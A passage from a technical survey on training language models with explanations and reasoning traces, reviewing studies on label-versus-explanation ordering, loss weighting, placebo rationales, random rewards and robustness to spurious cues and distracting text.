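For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the annotator explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A trainer can arrange the sentence pair, label and explanation in three ways.

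| Arrangement | What the model learns to write | What it must write in use |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | The reason, then "contradiction" | Both |
| Label first | "Contradiction", then the reason | The label, after which it can stop |
| Separate tasks | "Contradiction" when asked for a label, the reason when asked for a reason | The label |

Only explanation-first training lets the model use the explanation to choose the label, so the label can become more or less accurate depending on how good the explanation is. In the other two arrangements, the explanation can help only during training, by changing parameters that the label also depends on.

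In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) compared training a model to write an explanation before the label with training it to produce the two as separate tasks. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, wrote the explanations used to train a T5 transformer with 220 million. For the separate tasks, they added a short prefix to each input to indicate whether the model should produce a label or an explanation, and added a weighted explanation loss to the label loss, much as other researchers had done with highlights.

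| Dataset | Labels only | Explanation first | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| ANLI (a harder version of the same task) | 43.6% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 62.2% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 62.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Training the model to predict labels and generate explanations as separate tasks gave better results on all four datasets. It also required less data. With an eighth of e-SNLI, the model beat one trained on all of the dataset's labels. But some of that saving may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the explanations, which was over two thousand times larger. Human annotators would not supply that knowledge in the same form.

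### How a long explanation drowns out a label

The loss for one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training code usually averages this over every token in a batch. For a label of $T_y$ tokens and an explanation of $T_r$ tokens, the average is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T_y + T_r}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \ell_t^{\,\text{label}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \ell_t^{\,\text{explanation}}\right)$$

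Suppose the label is one token and the explanation is 200. The model gives the right label a probability of 50%, so the label's loss is 0.69, and the explanation's tokens have an average loss of 1. The average loss over all 201 tokens is (0.69 + 200) / 201, or 0.998. If the model became certain of the right label, this would fall only to 0.995. The model could get the same improvement by lowering the loss on each explanation token by about a third of a percent, perhaps by learning an annotator's favourite phrases.

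If the trainer averages the loss separately over the label and the explanation and adds the two averages, the total loss starts at 1.69. It falls 41%, to 1.00, when the model becomes certain of the correct label.

The label's weight in the average depends on the length of the explanation. The label is one token in 21 with a 20-token explanation and one in 501 with a 500-token explanation. Changing the order of label and explanation doesn't affect this, and neither does putting them in separate training examples, as long as the code still averages over all the tokens in the batch. Zaidan and Eisner had the same problem with highlights.

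Camburu and colleagues noticed that their explanation loss was much larger than their label loss because it summed over many words. They weighted the label loss by $\alpha$ and the explanation loss by $1 - \alpha$, tried nine values of $\alpha$, and chose 0.6 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

### Early results with human explanations

Even with that correction, e-SNLI's explanations did not improve accuracy. Camburu and colleagues used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The network scored 84.0% whether it was trained on labels alone or also learned to write an explanation after the label. When one network wrote the explanation first and a second chose the label from it, accuracy fell to 81.6–81.7%. The second network never saw the original sentences, so it could not correct errors or omissions in the explanation.

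Explanation-first training did produce better explanations. In samples of 100, Camburu and colleagues judged about 64% of the explanations correct with their best explanation-first design. They judged 35% correct with the label-first design, even though they counted only cases where the label was right. Training on explanations made almost no difference on two other datasets of the same kind, where the gains of 0.3 and 0.2 points were smaller than the variation between training runs.

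The first results on CommonsenseQA looked much better. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) had people explain the correct answers, creating a dataset called CoS-E. They trained GPT, an early language model, to write similar explanations from the question and the answer choices, without telling it which choice was right. A second model, BERT, then read the question with the explanation and picked an answer. They also tried giving BERT the human explanations during training but no explanations during testing.

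| Explanations given to BERT | Three answer choices | Five answer choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Human ones, in training only | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Generated ones, in training and in the test | 72.6% | 55.7% |

Generated explanations raised accuracy by nearly nine points on the version with three choices but lowered it by one point on the harder version with five. Rajani and colleagues found that many of the explanations behind the new errors contained the right answer, which BERT had not used. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated an explanation that a dresser drawer was the only place, but BERT chose a different answer. Explanations from the same GPT model also lowered accuracy on two other commonsense datasets, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

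Human explanations given only in training helped by about 1.5 points on both versions. This gain is small but more consistent than the larger one.

### What was in the explanations

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer. About 88% added no background knowledge, and just over half gave away the answer. Only 59 (5%) added knowledge without giving away the answer. For example, one explanation for why a punctured basketball would not be full of air was that air cannot stay in an object with a hole.

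Sun and colleagues then gave T5 explanations as extra input. This tests how useful the explanations are to a reader, which is easier than training a model to write them. They report that including explanations for just 5% of the training questions improved performance by 47%. This is a relative gain on the 59 questions with the best explanations, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9%, or from 24 correct answers to about 35.

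The comparison also favored explanations, because the model that scored 40.7% had never seen one in training but received them in the test. They seem to have disrupted its predictions. Across the full test set, adding explanations lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%, so some of the reported gain only reversed a loss that the explanations had caused.

QuaRTz, a dataset about how quantities relate, gives a fairer test. Each question comes with a general statement that cannot give away the answer, for example that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. T5 scored 70.9% without these statements and 81.5% when it had them for every training and test question. So explanations can help by adding knowledge, but T5 scored only 67.9% when 5% of the training questions had them.

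A model can also come to depend on written explanations. After training with a CoS-E explanation for every question, T5 scored 48.2% on questions without one, nearly nine points lower than when it was trained without explanations.

In practice, nobody writes explanations for new questions, so Sun and colleagues trained another T5 to generate them. Models trained and tested with generated explanations stayed below 47% accuracy, while a model that used no explanations reached 57.0%. ECQA is a more careful set of human explanations for the same questions. Human raters found background knowledge in over 60% of the ECQA explanations and in about 42% of those generated in the same style.

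The generated explanations lowered accuracy mainly when models received them in the test. Models trained on generated CoS-E explanations scored between 69% and 77% when they were tested with human ones, close to the 73% to 78% of models trained on human ones. This is probably because the people who wrote CoS-E knew the right answer, while the generator had to write explanations without necessarily having it. The highlights produced by Carton and colleagues' extractor were also much less useful than the human ones it imitated.

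### The same explanations in different arrangements

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of the arrangements. The researchers assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, including sentiment, topic and stance (whether a text is for or against something). Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, wrote 252,507 explanations. The researchers gave it the correct label each time and filtered out explanations that ended in a different label.

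They trained Qwen1.5 models of four sizes and tested them on five kinds of task. Besides explanation-first and label-first training, they tried two versions of separate-task training. The "mixed" version averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so long explanations still outweigh the labels. The other version calculates the explanation loss and the label loss separately, then adds them. The table gives average scores. In the test, the explanation-first models wrote out their reasoning, and all the others gave only a label.

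| Parameters | Labels only | Explanation first | Label first | Mixed | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 80.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 83.5 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Training with separate losses for labels and explanations was the only method that beat training on labels alone at every model size. The comparison with mixed training is the most informative, because the two methods use the same labels and explanations and differ mainly in how they average the loss. For the smallest model, mixed training scored about three points below labels alone, while separate losses scored nearly four points above, a difference of 6.5 points.

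Results from label-first training give some further support to the idea that long explanations outweigh labels during training. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell most on reading comprehension that requires common sense, from 89.5 to 77.3, and that task had the longest explanations of the five. Its scores on the other four tasks fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points.

The label's exact weight seems to matter little once it is substantial. When Shi and colleagues gave the label a quarter, a half or three quarters of the weight, the smallest model averaged 75.6, 77.2 and 76.7, all higher than its average when trained on labels alone.

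By contrast, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that label-first training beat explanation-first training on three English datasets of commonsense questions. Both beat training on labels alone, and the order was the same for all three small models they tried. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA with labels only, 67.2% with the explanation first and 70.9% with the label first. Explanation length may account for part of the disagreement between the studies. One example printed in the paper is only 24 words long, so it would dilute the label much less than an explanation of several hundred tokens. The tasks, languages and training methods also differed, and neither study isolates the cause. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that explanations placed after the label still helped when their words were shuffled, which raises doubts about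 what the model learns from them.

In both studies, small models did better when they did not have to write the explanation before answering. Even after training with separate losses, Shi and colleagues' smallest model scored 77.0 when it gave the label directly and 65.5 when it reasoned first. For the largest model, the gap was 3.7 points. Before this training, reasoning first had helped the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models by 1.2 and 1.8 points, so larger models may still do better when they reason first.

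The benefit of separate losses shrank as models grew, from 3.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.3 at 7 billion and 0.4 at 32 billion. This fits Hase and Bansal's suggestion that explanations may add little to what a model has already learned in pretraining.

Shi and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of task that they had left out of training.

| Task left out | 0.5B, labels only | 0.5B, separate losses | 7B, labels only | 7B, separate losses | 72B, no extra training |
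|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Stance | 44.5 | 51.0 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6 | 44.2 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 84.6 |

Training on explanations added about eight points on average to the smallest model's score and one point to the 7-billion-parameter model's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of half a point may be noise. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the 7-billion-parameter model beat one ten times its size on reading comprehension and stance. However, it had already beaten the larger model on reading comprehension when trained on labels alone, and on stance the explanations moved it from just behind to just ahead.

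### Accuracy, reliability and difficulty

Shi and colleagues' tasks involve understanding a text, and few require calculation. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested both comprehension and calculation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 18 datasets with 20,000 examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, which came before the answers, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

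Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. It rose by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. It fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on a set of customer reviews labelled positive or negative. Searching for better training settings reduced the drop on QQP to 4.7 points.

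Explanations had a more consistent effect on reliability, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For each question, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers, took the most common one, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

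where $N$ is the number of answers. This is the expected calibration error. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but right only 70% of the time, the error is 0.2.

On 12 of the 18 datasets, explanations gave a lower error than labels alone. The improvement closely tracked the change in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97 and a fitted line of

$$\Delta_{\text{calibration}} = 0.75\,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.046$$

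On this line, calibration still improves when accuracy falls by up to about six points. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. To account for the rest, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on labels can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, while a model also trained on explanations has more text to fit. If so, the dilution that weakens label learning also limits overconfidence.

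They attribute both effects to task difficulty, which they measured in three ways. The gain in accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how badly the model did when trained on labels alone. But that score is also the baseline for calculating the gain, and a low baseline leaves more room to improve, so some correlation would be expected anyway. The gain also correlated with the length of LLaMA-2's own explanations (0.71), but not with the length of GPT-3.5's.

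Difficulty is at best part of the reason, because explanations also lowered accuracy on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Another difference is that answers in the maths datasets depend on intermediate calculations.

### Why arithmetic gains and classification often does not

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the task is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The written solution is 3 × 2 = 6 pages, then 6 × 2 = 12 a week, then 12 × 52 = 624 a year. Each multiplication after the first uses the previous result, so the model benefits from using its own text as working memory.

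The written steps also narrow the search during training, since the model does not have to infer from "624" alone which operations to apply or that the calculation uses the 52 weeks in a year.

Sentiment and topic classification rarely need a chain of intermediate results like this. The evidence is already in the text, and a transformer can combine many words at once. An explanation might quote a few of those words and then state the label, but it doesn't supply an intermediate result that the model needed. It can even cause a wrong label, because the label now depends on the explanation, which may contain mistakes.

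Writing out its reasoning can help a model with tasks it otherwise does badly, but it can reduce accuracy on tasks the model already does well, because each step may introduce a mistake. For a rough calculation, suppose an answer needs three written steps and any mistake makes it wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will answer about 73% of questions correctly, compared with perhaps 20% if it answers directly. But if a model already classifies 95% of reviews correctly, writing three claims first, each with a 97% chance of being right, would reduce its accuracy to about 91%.

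The errors fit this account. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases where the model trained on explanations failed and the one trained on labels succeeded. In 75 the reasoning was wrong or missed the point, and in 23 it restated the problem. One case came from TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. When asked what position a baseball player named Willie Davis played, the model reasoned that the question was about a position, and so about an "entity". The dataset's label is "human being", which reflects a convention that a model can learn from examples but would struggle to derive by reasoning.

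Shi and colleagues looked at cases where a 7-billion-parameter model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors came from misreading the text rather than from faulty logic. In one case, the writer supported a ban on motorcycles and electric bikes after being hit by one on the pavement. The model took "support" to mean support for riding on the pavement, then reasoned consistently to the conclusion that the writer opposed the ban.

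Written steps help with arithmetic only if the model can produce good ones. On SVAMP, Hsieh and colleagues' small T5 gained 0.4 points when it wrote the explanation before the answer, while Zhu and colleagues' much larger LLaMA-2 gained over 40. Earlier work similarly found that chains of thought helped large versions of LaMDA and hurt a small one.

Process supervision grades reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so it always uses the explanation-first arrangement. Research on written explanations therefore predicts that supervising this reasoning will help on tasks that need intermediate results, if the model can produce them, and may reduce accuracy on tasks where the model can get the answer directly from the input.

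## Whether the content of the explanation does the work

Adding explanations to training gives a model new information, but it also adds a term to the loss, gives the model more text to predict and, if the explanation comes before the answer, lets it do more computation before answering. Any of the last three changes could raise accuracy even if the model learned nothing from the reasons themselves. Researchers can test for this by training the same model in the same way on reasons that are random, irrelevant, shuffled or wrong, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo.

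If $A$ is accuracy on the test, the gain from real reasons splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{labels}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{placebo}}) + (A_{\text{placebo}} - A_{\text{labels}})$$

Subtracting the score with placebo reasons from the score with real reasons gives the part of the gain that depends on the content of the reasons. The rest would have come from the placebo anyway. Suppose a model scores 60% with labels alone, 68% with real reasons and 67% with placebo reasons. Seven of the eight points gained then have nothing to do with content. This method only works if the placebo is harmless. If nonsense reasons reduced accuracy to 40%, the subtraction would give 28 points, but 20 of those would reflect the damage done by the nonsense.

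### Pointing a model at the wrong part of the picture

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. Models often learn to guess from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", for example, a model can do well without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this guessing because the most common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

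Two methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to correct the habit with human reasons. HINT used maps of the image regions people attend to, and SCR used regions identified from written explanations. Both measured reliance with gradients, as Ross and colleagues had, and penalised a model for relying more on other regions than on the relevant ones. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered. In one placebo they replaced each region's importance score $s$ with $1 - s$, which directed the model to the regions people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, fixed throughout training in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other.

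| Regions the model was trained to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those relevant to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people ignored | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The placebos gave essentially the whole gain, and none of the differences between kinds of region was statistically significant.

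Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76% in every version. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same in the test, both methods lowered accuracy. To check the explanation, they dropped the image regions altogether and added a loss term that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. For a correct answer with probability $p$, the total loss becomes

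$$-\ln p - \ln(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. The network can still rank the right answer first, but it pays a penalty for being sure. Applying this term to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9%, about as good as the human reasons.

Models trained on the human regions did rely on a relevant region more often than the placebo models when they answered correctly, but they still failed to do so for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, later found that the image data given to such models often lacks the relevant information, and that the methods can work much better when this is corrected. So the placebo results explain where the original gains came from, but they don't show that pointing to evidence in an image is useless.

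### Explanations with their words in random order

Wadhwa and colleagues ran similar controls on written explanations used in distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one wrote. The table adds the results for shuffled explanations to the GPT-2 results on CommonsenseQA from the previous section.

| Explanation in training | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
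| None | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Original | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Words shuffled | 34.6% | 69.6% |

When the explanation came after the label, shuffling its words reduced a gain of nearly eight points by about one. Keeping only the 15 words that most influenced the label gave 71.3% accuracy, and shuffling them gave 71.2%. But when the researchers replaced the explanation with 15 words similar in meaning to the correct answer, accuracy was 63.8%, barely above labels alone. The gain therefore came from the choice of words rather than the argument they formed. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, the influential words include "strength", "throw" and "faster", a list that serves much the same purpose as highlights.

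On QuaRel, a dataset of questions about physical comparisons, words picked by annotators helped GPT-2 less than words picked by a gradient method. GPT-2 scored 59.1% with labels alone, 67.1% with words that annotators picked from the explanations, and 71.3% with words picked by the gradient method.

A shuffled explanation placed before the label was a harmful placebo, because the model learned to write scrambled text and then had to answer from it. The 33-point drop therefore greatly overstates the value of a coherent explanation, which gained four points over labels alone. A row of identical filler tokens before the label is a more neutral placebo, since it gives the model extra computation but no information. The filler tokens helped somewhat, but never as much as real explanations.

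### Reasoning about a different problem

Process supervision deals with the text before the answer, where shuffled words did so much harm. Researchers often call this text a reasoning trace. Traces in ordinary language are hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed every cell the algorithm considered and every cell it finished with, so a program could check each step.

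The placebo training data paired each maze with the search trace from a different maze. The model read one maze, learned to write the other maze's search trace, and then had to give the correct path through the first.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
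| Random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually found more paths than models trained on correct traces. Writing some kind of trace helped, since the model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes.

Nobody has established why irrelevant traces worked so well. The extra tokens may have given the network room to compute the path internally. Learning to ignore the trace may also have helped, because a model that depends on its trace will go wrong whenever the trace does. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise consistency. Accuracy fell when they swapped only a small share of the traces, but recovered as the share approached 100%.

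The swapped traces were still orderly records of a real search, unlike Wadhwa and colleagues' scrambled sentences. This may be why the swapped traces did no harm as a placebo before the answer, while the scrambled sentences did severe harm.

### Wrong steps in the right form

Several studies of larger, pretrained models also suggest that form matters more than correctness. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 maths solutions written by a reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those solutions.

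| Solutions used in training | Average on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

They conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The table only partly supports this. Correct solutions added 9.6 points. Using solutions with wrong answers reduced that gain by about a third, and randomising 70% of the digits reduced it by almost half. But 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers come from just three fewer right answers on one of the four tests, which has only 30 questions. The results for shuffled and inserted steps are clearer because the drops are much larger.

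In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems and separated the 22,222 with right answers from the 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several models, training on the solutions with wrong answers kept 94.7% of the gain on maths tests. On the training problems themselves, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.5 points after training on solutions with wrong answers and by 23.3 after training on those with right answers, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

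A solution with a wrong final answer is a weak placebo, though, because a long solution with one mistake still consists mostly of sound steps, which a model can learn from.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used a stronger one, inserting an error into a calculation in each corrupted GSM8K solution and carrying it through the later steps. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When they varied the reasoning and the answer separately, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and wrong reasoning followed by the correct answer did the least. Much of the drop therefore came from the wrong answers, which makes it weaker evidence that the content of the reasoning matters.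 *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that wrong steps can still do harm when the answer is right, since removing such solutions gave better results than training on the full dataset.

Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy reached about 60% whether the solutions the model had first imitated were correct or corrupted. It reached 69.3% when the model had first imitated only eight short sums with wrong totals, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.9% for eight sums with correct totals and 35.0% with no examples. The scoring accepted only answers in a fixed format, so the sums may have helped largely by teaching that format. It is hard to see why wrong totals would work better than correct ones, so differences of about eight points may be mostly noise.

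Form also matters when the reasons come from people. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can be better training material than correct human ones. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the trained model would have written itself. A human explanation can therefore be sound and still be hard for a model to learn from.

### Where the steps do matter

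As the previous section explained, a model doing arithmetic can use its own text as working memory. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on multiplication and on problems solved by combining the results of smaller ones. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chain of thought made little difference, so the model needed the intermediate results but got little from the sentences around them.

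If a model uses an intermediate result, changing that result should change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks called BBH. Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it depended more on the written steps when the problems were harder for it.

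The alterations differed between datasets, which could also explain the pattern. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators in BBH's multistep arithmetic, as they had on GSM8K, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time. Placebo results from problems a model finds easy are therefore weak evidence about hard ones.

Tests like this can make copying look like reasoning. GSM8K solutions usually end with a line stating the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that corrupting the last third of a solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points when that line was removed. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends checking whether the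 model can answer without the reasoning, noting where the text states the answer, and corrupting each part of the chain in turn. Jia and Mu exclude the final line by cutting the solution short, but some of their alterations to the knowledge questions and BBH state a wrong answer outright. The 64.5% figure is the most convincing because the alterations behind it changed only the calculation.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the contribution of each part without corrupting anything. They defined the potential of a partial chain of thought $c_{<t}$ as the probability that the model will go on to reach the correct answer $y^*$ to the problem $x$:

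$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t}, x)$$

To estimate the potential, the researchers stopped at many points in a solution and typically sampled 128 continuations from each. On competition maths, the potential often jumped at a recognisable insight. An example of such an insight is noticing that $n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1$ equals $(n^2+3n+1)^2$. But it also jumped at steps that look trivial, and it barely moved at some that look difficult. Among one small model's correct solutions, 20% had a potential near zero until the very end, which usually meant a lucky guess.

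They also gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's solution, and as little as the first 20% let the weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. This is good evidence that content can help. The obvious placebo to try next would be the opening of a solution to a different problem. The uneven jumps complicate process supervision, because a person grading the steps cannot tell by reading them which ones the model needed.

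### Random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent placebo is a reward assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On newly generated calculations, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests another explanation, that random rewards sometimes reinforce useful behaviour the prompt already brings out. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

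For process supervision, the matching control would keep the reward for correct answers and shuffle the grades among the steps. Researchers would need to test the model on new problems and examine its reasoning, since accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded their random-wall model for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces stayed about 98% valid on loop-free mazes, so the decline is not inevitable.

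Training on valid reasoning does not rule out the problem either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on valid solutions to grade-school maths gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. It notes that useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the network. Neither study graded the steps during training, so neither can show how often this would happen under process supervision.

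Research with placebo reasons predicts that improved accuracy under process supervision will not be enough to show that the model has learned the approved reasoning.

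## Robustness to misleading cues and new data

Researchers can learn more about what a model relies on by changing the data so that bad reasons lead to wrong answers. Ross and colleagues describe a model, meant to help prioritise patients with pneumonia, that associated asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the training data had received better care. A link like this, which holds in the training data but gives no real reason for the label, is a spurious correlation.

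More labels from the same hospitals would not correct the mistake, and testing on more of their patients would not reveal it, because the link holds for those patients too. Researchers hope that human rationales will steer models away from such links. Newer models still have this problem. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists reliance on spurious correlations among the main causes of failure on new data. For example, a model may treat "no" or "never" as a sign of contradiction. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives vision models' reliance on background texture as a current example.

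Researchers have tested the hope in three ways. They plant a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data, they add distracting text to the test examples, or they test the model on data from another source.

### Planted cues

Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 3 always came with a shade of 180. In the test images, the shades were random. A network trained and tested on the original images scored 96% on the test. A network trained on the images with squares scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test. When the researchers penalised the network's sensitivity to the squares, test accuracy returned to the original level.

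A similar result came from attaching four measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast cancer, so that the species of flower always matched the diagnosis. The accuracy of a network trained without a penalty fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. A network penalized for relying on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

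In both cases, the experimenters had planted the cue and could mark it exactly, which makes the task much easier. On their toy images with two valid rules, marking about 1,000 images (5% of the dataset) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. But even when the cue is known, the usual way of choosing the penalty's strength can fail. Developers normally pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data, and if those data contain the same cue, this method will favour a network that uses it.

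Ross and colleagues also tried a method for misleading cues that nobody has identified in advance. They trained a network, found the inputs it relied on most, and trained another with a penalty on those inputs. They repeated this to get several accurate networks that relied on different inputs. One repetition was enough to get a network that didn't rely on the grey squares, although later networks sometimes went back to using them. An expert then has to choose among the networks, and must still be able to recognise a misleading cue.

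Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach a model the right ones, and that removing a known bad cue from the data is simpler. They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. The annotations marked the part of the head that showed the difference. To check what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri tested them on plain triangles and circles.

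After training on 1,000 drawings, networks averaged 84.6% with labels alone, 82.2% with Ross and colleagues' penalty, and 91.6% with Tao and Shokri's method. Tao and Shokri's method alternates between ordinary training and adjusting an internal layer so that the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region. Its advantage was clear in the smaller training sets but disappeared when 90% of the 1,000 drawings belonged to one class. So marking the right evidence can work without a list of bad cues, at least in simple images where one small region determines the answer.

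### Distracting text

A model with an extractor and a predictor should be robust to distracting text, because text that the extractor leaves out cannot mislead the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding text that left the correct answer unchanged. For the FEVER claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only a point or two, but sentences written to resemble the question or the evidence lowered them much more.

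The table shows scores before and after adding these purpose-built distractors. SQuAD is a dataset where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and its "human highlight" is the sentence containing the answer.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Extractor and predictor, no human highlights | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
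| Extractor and predictor, human highlights | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

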